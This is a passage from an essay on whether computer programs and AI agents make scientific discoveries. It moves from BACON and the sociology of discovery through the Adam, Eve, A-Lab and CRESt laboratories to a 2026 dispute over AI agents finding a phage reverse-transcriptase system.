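KEKADA's new problem was a small one within a subject that people had chosen, so it answers only part of the objection. The part about caring is harder, because "someone would care" refers to people, and a program has no stake in planets or urea. But a scientist who chooses a problem because colleagues will care about it is making a prediction, and a program could make that prediction too, well or badly. If the objection is that old programs were given their problems, it is true but does not extend to later ones. The claim that only a being with its own interests can pose a problem is one of principle, and the art students are not evidence for it.

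### Does a community have to agree?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes sociological theories in which scientists award the label "discovery" afterwards. Thomas Kuhn's example was oxygen. Carl Scheele prepared the gas but did not publish until after 1777. Joseph Priestley prepared it in 1774 and took it for something else. Antoine Lavoisier used it to explain burning in 1777, but thought it was a principle of acidity combined with the substance of heat. Kuhn concluded that the discovery could not be assigned to any one moment or person.

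The British sociologist Harry Collins interviewed physicists about gravitational waves, which Joseph Weber reported in 1969 that he had detected with large aluminium bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. To decide who was right, physicists needed to know whose detector worked, but the obvious sign of a working detector is that it picks up the waves, if there are any. Collins argued that experiments alone could not break this circle, and that physicists broke it partly by judging one another's competence. The physicist and historian Allan Franklin replied that they had ordinary scientific reasons for rejecting Weber's result, such as calibration tests and an error in one of his computer programs.

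In a 1989 paper in *Social Studies of Science*, Peter Slezak called discovery by computer an "empirical refutation" of the Strong Programme, a school of sociology that explains scientists' beliefs, true or false, by social causes. He argued that social causes were unnecessary because BACON had found Kepler's law from the data without having colleagues, a reputation or a social class.

Collins answered that the social part came before anyone ran the program. People had collected the data, thrown out the bad measurements and decided which quantities mattered. Someone also had to set BACON's tolerance, which meant deciding how much error to ignore, and Collins's physicists were arguing about that same question. I think Slezak showed only that the step from a clean table to a formula needs no social process, which is less than he claimed. That still matters, because some sociologists had written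 as if every step needed one.

Downes emphasizes the social side of discovery, as the encyclopedia does. In *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, Downes credits Simon with arguing early on, against Popper, that discovery can be rational, but objects that Simon's claims about how discovery happens lack evidence and disregard its social dimension. Downes thinks Simon's project is best understood as "android epistemology", a study of how a machine ought to form beliefs. Simon had offered four kinds of evidence, including historical studies and the student experiment, but admitted that the fourth, new discoveries by programs, was "all too rare".

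Even if the sociologists are right that a discovery is whatever a scientific community accepts as one, a program's result would count as a discovery once the community accepted it. But their view has trouble with late recognition. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and biologists took little notice until 1900. Most people would say that Mendel had discovered the laws by 1866 and that the biologists were slow. Recognition explains who gets credit for a discovery much better than it explains who made it.

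### Results without understanding

BACON had no concept of a planet. One could argue that it therefore discovered nothing, and that a formula explains nothing until someone understands why it holds.

Kepler did not know why his law holds either. Newton explained it in 1687, and the law was part of what he worked from. The survey *Scientific Discovery* mentions a demonstration by the philosopher Elie Zahar that the inverse-square law of gravity follows from Kepler's third law. For a circular orbit the steps are short. A planet at distance D with period P moves at a speed of 2πD/P, and anything moving in a circle accelerates towards the centre at its speed squared divided by D. So

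acceleration = 4π²D/P².

Kepler's law makes P² equal to a constant k times D³. Substituting this gives

acceleration = 4π²/(kD²),

which falls with the square of the distance. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its acceleration should be 1/1.524², or 0.43 of the Earth's. The measured distance and period give the same figure.

Although the formula explained nothing by itself, it was one of the most valuable results in the history of science. The survey calls deductions like Zahar's "exposure" because they bring out what the premises already contain. By that standard, Newton's step was analysis, and nobody took it publicly for decades after Kepler published.

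The objection is more serious for systems that give correct answers in a form nobody can read. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of what entitles people to say that such a system has produced knowledge or understanding if they don't understand how it works. A partial answer is to extract something readable, as Cranmer and colleagues did when they turned what a neural network had learned about dark matter into a formula. Where this is impossible, people may have a reliable prediction without an explanation.

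John Searle argued in 1980 that a machine can never understand what symbols mean just by following rules for them, however good its answers are. That is a limit in principle if he is right, and no result from a program could refute him. For the same reason, his argument has little bearing on whether the program's results are true, new or important.

### Four tests of a result

Valdés-Pérez's four tests are that knowledge should be novel, interesting, plausible and intelligible. They avoid most of these disputes because they apply whether a person or a machine produced the knowledge. For each test, the early programs provide examples that pass and examples that fail.

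| Criterion | A result that meets it | A result that does not |
|---|---|---|
| novel | Meta-DENDRAL's rules for ketoandrostanes | AM's prime numbers |
| interesting | Swanson's link between magnesium and migraine | AM's set of even primes, which has one member |
| plausible | Graffiti's inequality, which held for every graph it had stored | AM's conjecture that two numbers whose product is a square are both squares |
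| intelligible | the rule that a methyl group breaks off a steroid | the raw numbers inside a trained neural network |

Whether a result is interesting or new depends on the field, so a program can start to meet either criterion without any change in how it works. Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history, and AM's concept of prime numbers was new only in the first sense.

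People can understand a claim without being able to explain why it is true. Doctors prescribed aspirin from 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane worked out how it reduces pain and inflammation only in 1971. Before then, doctors understood the statement "aspirin relieves pain" and could test it, use it and look for the reason. They could also use a list of a million numbers that predicts which drugs will relieve pain, but the list would not give them a statement they could understand.

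## What changed when machines began to run experiments?

DENDRAL, HYPGENE and KEKADA could not run experiments, so each had to work with whatever results people supplied. A closed loop, in which a system's own results determine which experiment it runs next, removes this limit.

### FAHRENHEIT and the drop of mercury

King credits Jan Żytkow, who helped write BACON, with the first use of an AI system to control laboratory equipment directly. In *Automated Discovery in a Chemistry Laboratory*, Żytkow, Zhu and Hussam (1990) describe connecting FAHRENHEIT, a successor to BACON, to an electrochemical cell at George Mason University. The cell detects tiny amounts of cadmium, lead and copper in water by applying pulses of voltage and recording the current. Each metal produces a peak whose position identifies the metal and whose height shows how much is present. The chemists wanted to know how the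 peaks change with the size of the pulse so they could choose the best pulse size.

The electrode is a hanging drop of mercury, which deteriorates with use. FAHRENHEIT ran the same measurement twenty times in two hours to find how long the peak heights stayed constant. Based on the results, the team decided to replace the drop after every seven measurements. The program then tried seven pulse sizes in 50 minutes, located 21 peaks, and found six formulas for how their positions and heights changed.

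Where the team could compare these results with those of a chemist working on the same problem, the two agreed within experimental error. The formulas were therefore not new, but the team estimated that one minute of the program's analysis replaced more than a day of a research assistant's work. However, installing the system took months, and a person had to change the mercury and carry the limit of seven over to the second experiment.

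Running its own experiments also let FAHRENHEIT measure error. BACON used one tolerance for everything, which could produce false results. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and a quantity takes the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Its fourth powers are 0.0001, 0.0016 and 0.0081, which differ by less than 0.01, so BACON would report that the fourth power is constant. FAHRENHEIT could repeat a measurement and work out a separate error for each quantity. This answers part of Collins's objection that a person had to decide how much error BACON should ignore.

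### A logical model of yeast

FAHRENHEIT looked for formulas, but Ross King's group at Aberystwyth, in Wales, wanted a machine that would test explanations. The group chose baker's yeast, which has about 6,000 genes. In 2005, roughly 30% of them had no known function. Biologists have strains of yeast that each lack one gene. If the missing gene codes for an enzyme that the cell needs to make an essential nutrient, the strain will not grow on a plain medium, but it may grow if someone adds the nutrient or a substance that the cell can still turn into it.

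*The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) describes a model of how yeast makes three such nutrients, the amino acids tryptophan, phenylalanine and tyrosine. The model is written in Prolog, a logic-based programming language. It treats each substance as a point and each enzyme as an arrow from one substance to another, and it predicts growth if a path leads from the medium to all three amino acids.

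The program used the model to predict, for example, that a cell unable to make tryptophan would not grow. It also reasoned backwards, by abduction, from a cell that did not grow to the hypothesis that the cell could not make tryptophan. Such a hypothesis can be wrong, because the cell may lack something else, so each one needed a test. Every hypothesis had the form "gene X codes for the enzyme that carries out reaction Y".

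### Choosing between two experiments

The chemicals the robot could add varied greatly in price. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* lists anthranilate at 10, phenylpyruvate at 30 and phosphoenol pyruvate at 9,375 on its price scale.

Suppose a strain does not grow and three hypotheses remain. The missing gene may code for the enzyme that makes anthranilate (a precursor of tryptophan), phenylpyruvate (a precursor of phenylalanine) or hydroxyphenylpyruvate (a precursor of tyrosine). Adding anthranilate restores growth only if the first hypothesis is true, and adding phenylpyruvate only if the second is. If neither restores growth, the third is true. The robot can run the two experiments in either order, and needs the second only if the first does not restore growth.

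| First experiment | Expected cost if each hypothesis has a probability of 1/3 | Expected cost if the probabilities are 5%, 80% and 15% |
|---|---|---|
| anthranilate | 10 + 2/3 × 30 = 30 | 10 + 0.95 × 30 = 38.5 |
| phenylpyruvate | 30 + 2/3 × 10 = 36.7 | 30 + 0.20 × 10 = 32 |

The cheaper experiment should come first if the hypotheses are equally probable, but if the phenylpyruvate hypothesis has a probability of 80%, the more expensive one should come first because it will probably end the search.

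If the test shows that phenylpyruvate does not restore growth, that hypothesis is ruled out, and the other two rise from 5% and 15% to 25% and 75%. This assumes a reliable reading, but King and colleagues put the noise in the first robot's growth tests at about 25%, mostly from contamination. If a quarter of readings are wrong, one negative result lowers the probability of the phenylpyruvate hypothesis only from 80% to 57%, so it remains the most probable of the three.

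With many hypotheses, finding the cheapest sequence of experiments takes far too much computing, so the program used an estimate. Craven (2009), in *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project*, sets it out. For each possible experiment,

estimated cost = C + p × c × J₁ + (1 − p) × c × J₀.

C is the price of the experiment, and c is the average price of the others. The probability of growth, p, is the sum of the probabilities of the hypotheses that predict growth. J₁ and J₀ are estimates of how many more experiments the robot will need if the strain grows and if it does not, respectively. Each is the average, over the remaining hypotheses, of log₂(1/probability), rounded up. With eight equally probable hypotheses left, the estimate is three, because three yes-or-no results can cut eight to four, then two, then one. The robot runs the experiment with the lowest estimated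 cost, updates the hypotheses and repeats the calculation.

### The 2004 comparison

The group tested this method on eight genes whose functions biologists already knew. The robot could add any of nine chemicals, alone or in pairs, which made 45 possible experiments for each gene and 360 in all. Running all of them would have taken about 180 days, so the group limited the test to five rounds, or ten days.

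*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) compared the robot's method of choosing experiments with always choosing the cheapest and with choosing at random. The robot's method cost a third as much as the cheapest-first rule and a hundredth as much as random choice. The cheapest-first rule is the fairer comparison, because 9 of the 45 experiments include phosphoenol pyruvate, which is expensive, and random choice will often pick one of them. Nine graduate students in computer science and biology also tried the task, and the best of them needed about as many rounds as the robot.

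All of this was rediscovery. The group had built the model to fit both the published biology and its own growth experiments, so the right answer was always among the hypotheses. For five of the eight genes, experiments with the nine chemicals could not narrow the answer to a single enzyme. People moved the plates of yeast in and out of the incubators, but nobody helped choose the experiments or interpret the results.

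### Adam's twenty hypotheses

King's group next built Adam, a robot that went into service at the end of 2005. King also uses the name for the 2004 system. The new robot was about the size of a small office cubicle and had incubators, liquid-handling machines, three robot arms and a freezer full of yeast strains. It could start 1,000 experiments a day, each lasting several days. Its model covered about 1,200 genes and 800 substances.

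The group gave Adam the problem of orphan enzymes, enzymes that yeast is known to have but whose genes nobody has identified. King's *Scientific American* article *Rise of the Robo Scientists* describes one of them, 2-aminoadipate transaminase, which yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine. Adam's software searched a database for the same enzyme in other organisms and found a rat gene that codes for it. It then searched the yeast genome for genes whose proteins resemble the rat protein and found three. Proteins with similar sequences often do similar jobs, so each of the three became a hypothesis about which gene codes for the yeast enzyme.

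To test them, Adam grew strains lacking each gene, with and without chemicals related to the reaction, and compared them with normal yeast. Biologists had already found the genes whose loss stops growth altogether, so Adam had to detect small differences in growth rate. It measured how much light passed through the cultures more than 6.6 million times.

Adam produced and tested twenty hypotheses about thirteen enzymes.

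| Outcome | Hypotheses |
|---|---|
| new, and supported by Adam's experiments | 12 |
| already supported by published work that Adam's database had missed | 6 |
| probably wrong | 1 |
| new, but with results that could be due to chance | 1 |

The six that others had already published provide a useful check, because Adam's software reached them without that evidence. The group also tested the transaminase by hand, purifying the proteins made by the three genes, and all three carried out the reaction. One of these genes was among the six already in the literature, so the manual tests directly confirmed two of the twelve new findings. The other ten rest on growth measurements, which are indirect. King wrote two years after publication that, as far as he knew, no one outside the group had tried to reproduce the results.

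The probable mistake concerned a gene that Adam's software matched to glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. Experiments with eleven chemicals supported the match. But the gene is known to code for part of a protein that regulates other enzymes, and Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues explain in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (2010) that this could also account for the slower or faster growth seen in the experiments. Adam's model did not represent that kind of regulation, so if that was the true explanation, more experiments of the same sort would not have exposed the mistake.

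### Were the findings already in the model?

King's group considered the objection that Adam's findings were implicit in what people had programmed. The objection goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could only "do whatever we know how to order it to perform". King answers with Alan Turing's argument that teachers do not get all the credit for what their pupils discover.

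Thirteen enzymes and about 6,000 genes make 78,000 possible pairs. Adam's notation could express any of them, but the model and the database didn't settle which were correct. The growth experiments provided evidence that nobody had before. Lovelace's objection is stronger when applied to the choice of question and the assumption that similar proteins do similar jobs, both of which came from people.

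The physicists Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate, and Elihu Abrahams made a different criticism in a letter to *Science* in June 2009. *Make way for robot scientists* (Byrne, Liakata and colleagues, 2009) quotes the letter as claiming that normal science "does not contribute very much to the advancement of knowledge". Anderson and Abrahams thought that machines might do normal science, but that no mechanism could produce a scientific revolution. King's group replied that this view of normal science dismisses nearly everything scientists do. The group agreed that nobody could yet automate a revolution and that Adam's findings were "modest", but argued that a critic's failure to imagine a mechanism does not show that none exists. Chess programs had improved gradually until they beat the world champion, and the group expected the same in science.

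The reply is right about normal science. The twelve findings would have been publishable if a student had made them, and the transaminase result may settle a puzzle about fifty years old. The chess comparison is weaker because the board and the legal moves never change, so a better chess program searches the same space more effectively. A faster Adam would still have got the glutaminase wrong until someone added regulation to its model. A revolution usually needs a new representation, and gradual improvement within a fixed one does not show how a machine would get it.

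### Eve and the search for drugs

Eve, the group's second robot, screened compounds that might become drugs. It started with a fixed library of compounds and a target, such as an enzyme that a parasite needs. Ordinary screening tests the whole library, but Eve first tested only part of it. It then checked the compounds that seemed to work, fitted a model that predicts a compound's effect from its structure, and used the model to choose which compounds to test next.

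Choosing compounds with a model saves money on those that are unlikely to work, but it can miss a good one that the model underrates. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (2015) compares the costs and concludes that this approach is more economical than standard screening. Eve's best-known result is that TNP-470, a compound developed against cancer, strongly inhibits an enzyme of *Plasmodium vivax*, one of the parasites that cause malaria. This result does not show that the compound would cure a patient.

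Adam and Eve both ran closed loops, but their results had different uses. A failed prediction made an explanation less probable in Adam, whereas in Eve it meant that a compound scored badly and the model changed slightly. Scientists can use a true statement about a gene to predict how yeast will behave in untested conditions, but a compound's top score applies only to that compound and that test. In Robohub's *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026), King says that Eve "optimises a process, rather than doing pure science", and that most automated laboratories do the same. His group's newest system, Genesis, again studies how yeast cells work.

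The answer to Eve's question was already among its candidates, and Coley and colleagues describe choosing from a short, fixed list as the most constrained search possible. In that sense, Eve's work was analysis. But the TNP-470 result was a new fact about a disease that infects millions of people, and it probably matters to more people than any of Adam's genes. King's survey grades autonomy separately from importance, on a scale from 0 to 5. Systems that run closed loops within limits set by people are at level 3, and the survey notes that such a system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial work.

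### The A-Lab's 41 materials

In November 2023 *Nature* published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, by Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues at Berkeley. In 17 days, their A-Lab made 41 "novel" compounds out of 58 attempted. The targets were compounds that computer calculations by the Materials Project and Google DeepMind had predicted to be stable. Software trained on published papers proposed a recipe for each one. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and an X-ray instrument measured the products. If a recipe failed, the system used the results to choose another.

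The loop depends on reading the X-ray pattern correctly. Atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays at particular angles, so each substance produces a pattern of peaks, but similar crystals have similar patterns. Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton found many of the readings unconvincing. In a 2024 paper, they and their colleagues concluded that none of the materials was new. They argued that the calculations had put each metal in its own place in the crystal, but in real powders similar metals often share places at random. A supposedly new, ordered compound could therefore be a disordered one that chemists had known for years.

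VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that Ceder conceded a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the system had. In 2026 the journal printed an *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the patterns by hand, withdrew one compound because the system's training data had included it by mistake, and judged the evidence for four others inconclusive. The count is now 36 compounds out of 57, and the article's title refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

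The corrected article no longer claims that the materials are new, so the critics have won their main point. The two sides still disagree about how often the system was right. The critics thought it had misidentified most of its products, while the team stands by 36 of 40 after a reanalysis that other scientists reviewed. Even by the team's figures, the system did not make the discovery that the original title announced, though making 36 compounds in 17 days is a notable feat of automation.

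The dispute shows a risk of closing the loop. If the system misreads a pattern as a success, it stops looking for a better recipe, and no chemist sees the result until the run is over. A-Lab's novelty claim also failed for a reason unrelated to the robots: a compound missing from one database may already have been made. An incomplete database had misled Adam in the same way, since six of its hypotheses concerned genes whose roles had already been published.

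### A fuel-cell catalyst from 900 recipes

A self-driving laboratory can avoid that trouble by aiming for performance that people can measure. In September 2025, Ju Li's group at MIT described one such system, CRESt, in *Nature*. It looked for a catalyst for fuel cells that run on formate, a simple salt. CRESt combined a statistical method for choosing the next mixture with language models that drew on published papers and took instructions in plain English. Robots made and tested the mixtures.

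In three months CRESt tried more than 900 mixtures and ran 3,500 tests. The best mixture, a catalyst of eight elements, gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium, an expensive metal. The group then used it to build a working fuel cell that produced record power for its type with a quarter of the precious metal in earlier devices.

Even in steps of 10%, eight elements allow 19,448 mixtures. The system tested 900, so the winner is the best mixture it tested and may not be the best possible one. People chose the reaction and the measure of success, and they did most of the work of diagnosing failed experiments. Repeated runs of the same recipe often gave different results, and the group used cameras and image-reading models to look for causes, such as a sample that had shifted by a millimetre.

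## Did AI agents discover an enzyme system in 2026?

Adam's hypotheses all had the same form, and the A-Lab worked through a list of target compounds. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, announced a find that nobody had specified in advance. It had set about 950 AI agents to search a huge collection of genetic data. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as code and databases. One agent picked out an enzyme with a strange pattern of repeated DNA beside its gene. Anthropic called this a discovery, but within a week some biologists had objected to the word, and a researcher in Copenhagen had said that his team had already found the pattern.

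### Reverse transcriptases and repeated DNA

DNA is a chain made from four kinds of chemical letters, A, C, G and T. To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA, a similar molecule, and usually builds a protein from the RNA. A reverse transcriptase is an enzyme that copies in the other direction, from RNA into DNA. HIV needs one to insert its genes into the DNA of a patient's cells, and laboratories use them to detect viruses that keep their genes in RNA, such as the one that causes Covid-19.

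Bacteria have reverse transcriptases too, and often use them as a defence against phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Many of these enzymes work with a partner protein and an RNA that doesn't code for protein. The DNA for all three tends to be close together, so a biologist who finds a reverse transcriptase with no known function looks at the neighbouring DNA for clues.

Repeats are a good clue. Here is an invented stretch of DNA:

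`GTTCCATACGAGTTCCACGTTAGTTCCAAATGC`

The sequence GTTCCA occurs three times, with five other letters after each copy. If the letters were random, the chance of finding those six at any given place would be 1 in 4,096 (4⁶). For a sequence of 29 letters the chance is about 1 in 3 × 10¹⁷, so a repeat of that length needs an explanation. It may be an accident, because cells sometimes slip and copy the same stretch of DNA twice, or the repeats may have a function. Many bacteria have arrays of repeats called CRISPR, which help them recognise and destroy phages, and biologists have turned that system into a tool for editing genes.

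### How the search ran

Databases of genetic sequences double in size about every four years, and only software can search them. The usual software starts from a known system, collects its relatives and sorts them by a list of features that people wrote beforehand. The paper behind the announcement, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes novelty in such a search as "prescribed in advance". DENDRAL's planner had the same limit. An expert who reads the raw sequence can notice a feature that isn't on the list, but no expert can read a billion sequences. The team wanted to find out whether language models could read the sequences and notice such features.

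*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search in detail. The team gave the agents one brief, which was to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. The agents ran on the model Claude Mythos 5. On each task, one agent planned and did the work and a second reviewed it. Agents could also open new tasks as they went.

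The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input. Their 949 sessions used 215.6 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes), or about a long novel's worth per session. They collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

The best-known of those reports began as a side task. An agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual reverse transcriptase and noted that a repeat pattern was visible "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed its report.

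"By eye" is a figure of speech, since the model receives text and not a picture, but the remark seems to describe what happened. Yoon and colleagues traced the behaviour to specific signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. No one had written a rule for spotting arrays, the way DENDRAL's chemists wrote rules for ketones.

Programs that search for tandem repeats have existed since the 1990s, and one of them could have found this array quickly if someone had run it on the right stretch of DNA. The agent's contribution was to look there and to treat what it found as worth following up.

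### What people chose, and what they did in the laboratory

People chose the enzyme family, the database and the arrangement of agents. They chose well, because recent research had already found several bacterial reverse transcriptases with unexpected abilities. The team also knew the field. Two of its six members, Nicholas Perry and Matthew Durrant, were first authors on a 2024 paper about bridge RNAs, which guide an enzyme that moves pieces of DNA. Bridge RNAs are encoded right beside that enzyme's gene, so Perry and Durrant would have known that the DNA next to an enzyme's gene is worth examining. According to Anthropic, though, its scientists gave the agents only the first prompt and left them to judge which candidates looked interesting.

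The laboratory work came afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the company as saying that human scientists do all of it. The scientists confirmed that the array is active, meaning that its DNA produces a set of distinct short RNAs. The team also checked other researchers' published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. Fifteen minutes after infection, RNAs from the array made up as much as 8% of all the phage's RNA. That is a large share for one short stretch of DNA in a large viral genome, so a copying accident is less likely.

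The team named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes, and it has three parts:

- a reverse transcriptase, which earlier studies had already identified
- a partner gene next to it, whose job nobody knows
- an array of units about 200 letters long, in which a short sequence recurs between 3 and 21 times.

ART has none of the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR arrays. Yoon and colleagues suggested that a set of different RNAs might direct the enzyme, much as guide RNAs direct CRISPR enzymes. They had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs.

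Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a "Claude-led discovery" that might be a new way to edit genes. The experiments do not show that ART edits anything, and on 28 October Anthropic's web page still listed its function as unknown.

### Is noticing the easy part?

One biologist's reply to the announcement spread widely online, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed it. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports the biologist's argument that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often easy, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does.

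Research on another bacterial reverse transcriptase, DRT9, shows how much work that can take. Tang, Žedaveinytė and Burman, in *Protein-primed homopolymer synthesis by an antiviral reverse transcriptase*, describe a defence system in which the enzyme makes long chains of a single DNA letter, A. The group froze the molecules and imaged them with electrons, which showed that an RNA holds the enzyme complex together and serves as the template for the chain. Biochemical experiments then identified the parts of the enzyme that probably start each chain. The group also found that the phage carries triggers for the process and the bacterium carries silencers. Nobody has yet done the equivalent imaging for ART.

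Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) defends the word "discovers" with historical examples. It cites restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular sequences; an enzyme from a Yellowstone hot spring that made modern DNA copying possible; and CRISPR. It says each of these discoveries began when a scientist noticed something odd in nature.

The examples are true, but they are all successes. Biologists have also noticed many odd stretches of DNA that led to no discovery, so a list of famous cases can't show how much a new oddity is worth. The paper's title, in which the agents "discover" the enzymes, is less careful than the conclusion in its abstract that language models can "initiate biological discoveries".

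Still, the critics' standard is too strict if taken literally. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a doctoral student at Cambridge, noticed odd marks on the charts from a radio telescope, and they turned out to come from a source that pulsed every 1.3 seconds. Almost everyone says she discovered pulsars, though nobody knew what they were until the following year. Her finding mattered at once because no known star behaved like that. An array of repeats is much less surprising because biologists already know many kinds.

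So the complaint is mostly about significance, and it would apply equally to a student who had found ART by hand. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes several scientists who take a similar view. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results preliminary. Feng Zhang, who helped develop CRISPR as a gene-editing tool, found them "genuinely intriguing" and worth pursuing.

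Another objection concerns how much of the work the machine did. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said that such systems are "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". MIT Technology Review complained that AI companies present their systems as discoverers rather than as tools like microscopes.

The agents did grunt work, counting repeats and searching the literature, but unlike a microscope they also chose what to look at. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought the real change was that the agents took a broad direction and used their own judgement about what mattered in the data. He also thought that most of the work lies in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. Both points seem right.

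### Who gets the credit for CRISPR?

Anthropic chose the comparison with CRISPR, and the history of CRISPR gives some support to each side.

| Year | Who | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues in Osaka | five copies of a 29-letter sequence beside a gene in *E. coli*, with no known purpose |
| 1993–2000 | Francisco Mojica and colleagues in Alicante | similar repeats in salt-loving microbes, then in many other species |
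| 2002 | Ruud Jansen and colleagues | the name CRISPR, and the *cas* genes beside the repeats |
| 2005 | Mojica's group and two others | a match between phage DNA and the letters that separate the repeats |
| 2007 | Rodolphe Barrangou, Philippe Horvath and colleagues | proof that bacteria become immune to a phage by adding pieces of its DNA to the array |
| 2012 | Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues | a way to make the protein Cas9 cut DNA at a place of one's choosing |

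Ishino's group came across the repeats by chance while studying the neighbouring gene. The group reported them in a few lines and wrote that their significance was unknown. Eighteen years later, researchers first worked out what the array was for by studying the DNA sequences between the repeats, which are a record of past infections.

Historians credit Ishino with first reporting the repeats, Mojica with recognising them as a widespread family and proposing that they form an immune system, and Barrangou and Horvath with proving it. The 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Charpentier and Doudna for a method of editing genes, a further step beyond knowing what the repeats do. Ishino discovered the repeats but not bacterial immunity. On the evidence so far, the agents have likewise found ART but not shown what it does.

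Mojica worked out what the CRISPR repeats were for by comparing sequences with a database, and AI agents can do that kind of work. Barrangou and Horvath had to grow bacteria, infect them and see which survived. At Anthropic, people still do that kind of experiment, though this may change soon.

In one recent case, the same team did both parts. Researchers in Zhang's laboratory at MIT searched databases for relatives of a CRISPR protein and sorted the results with a language model trained on proteins. According to the university's McGovern Institute, one group of proteins stood out because regularly spaced repeats accompanied its genes. The team then showed that the repeats encode RNA guides, which some of these proteins use to find and cut DNA. They called the systems TIGR-Tas and announced them in 2025.

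The institute credited Zhang's team with the discovery, and nobody suggested crediting the language model. This is reasonable, since the model only sorted the proteins and people did the rest. In Anthropic's search, an agent also picked out the pattern and decided that it deserved a report, so there is more reason to mention the software. But the bigger difference is that Zhang's team could state what its repeats do.

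### Had someone already found it?

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, specialises in these enzymes. In *UG/Abi*, Mestre, Gao and colleagues, including Zhang, surveyed a large and varied family of bacterial reverse transcriptases involved in defence. Martínez Ron (2026), in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*, reports Mestre's claim that he described the system in 2022 and shared the data with Claude.

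Mestre used Claude heavily during his doctorate. According to Recul, his private Claude account contained drafts of his dissertation and his analyses of these systems. He told CNN that his work and Anthropic's were "essentially the same finding". He wondered whether the company's team had learned from his conversations, which Anthropic denies. Mestre, who has since stopped using Claude, doesn't allege that the company took his work on purpose, and he accepts that he can't show that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human guidance than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

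Suppose he did find the pattern in 2022. The overlap would then have at least three possible explanations.

The simplest explanation is coincidence. The phage sequences are in public databases and many researchers study reverse transcriptases, so two searches could easily find the same array. This happened with CRISPR, when Mojica found repeats in a quite different microbe six years after Ishino did.

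Another possibility is that text from Mestre's chats entered the data Anthropic used to train the model. The evidence from the search counts somewhat against this. The session transcripts show that the agent read the DNA, remarked on the repeats and then analysed them, and the signals inside Mythos 5 respond to repeated DNA generally, so the model could have recognised the array without having met a description of it. But something in its training could still have made it more likely to open that stretch of DNA. Searching the training data for Mestre's text would be a much better test, and only Anthropic can do that.

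Mestre suggests that people steered the agents more than the announcement implies. The brief, as Constantin describes it, mentions new reverse transcriptase systems but not repeats. The team's expertise certainly shaped the choice of enzyme family, but that would explain why the agents were looking in the right area, not why they stopped at this particular array.

No outsider could compare the two findings in mid-October, because Mestre's was still unpublished. Anthropic had posted its paper to the preprint server bioRxiv on 11 October. Scientists usually give priority to whoever publishes first, which favours Anthropic. Dated drafts could still show that Mestre saw the array years earlier, as Scheele prepared oxygen before others published on it. That would make Mestre the first to see the pattern without changing what the agents did, since an agent that searches the literature can't find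 an unpublished dissertation. Adam and the A-Lab, by contrast, missed results that were already in print.

### The five questions

People set the broad problem of finding new reverse transcriptase systems. The narrower question of what a row of repeats was doing beside this enzyme came from an agent. KEKADA also moved from a surprising result to a new problem, but only in a simulation. The agent found the surprising repeats in data that no one had remarked on, as far as the published record shows.

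The agents had far more freedom than Meta-DENDRAL, because they could read raw sequence and write their own code to examine it. They used this freedom to recognise an array, an idea biologists have had since the 1980s. All the concepts they used were standard in molecular biology, and they neither needed nor produced a new one.

The result had not been published before, and whether specialists already knew of it depends on what Mestre's files contain. People tested it, partly with data from other laboratories. Nobody has explained what ART does, and Meta-DENDRAL's steroid rules also came without an explanation.

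ART is therefore a modest discovery. It is a real structure, active in infected cells, that no one had described in print. AI agents did most of the work of finding it, within an area that experts had picked. Its importance depends on experiments on the short RNAs and the partner gene. If those experiments show that the RNAs guide the enzyme to a target, whoever shows this, human or machine, will have made the larger discovery.

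## How much of a discovery do the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 make?

Other recent systems, many of which companies call AI scientists, divide the work between people and machines differently from the ART search. King, who built the robots Adam and Eve, distinguishes four classes of system in his 2026 survey.

| Class | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| scientific assistant | supports one or more activities while a person directs it closely | a program that searches papers or reads images |
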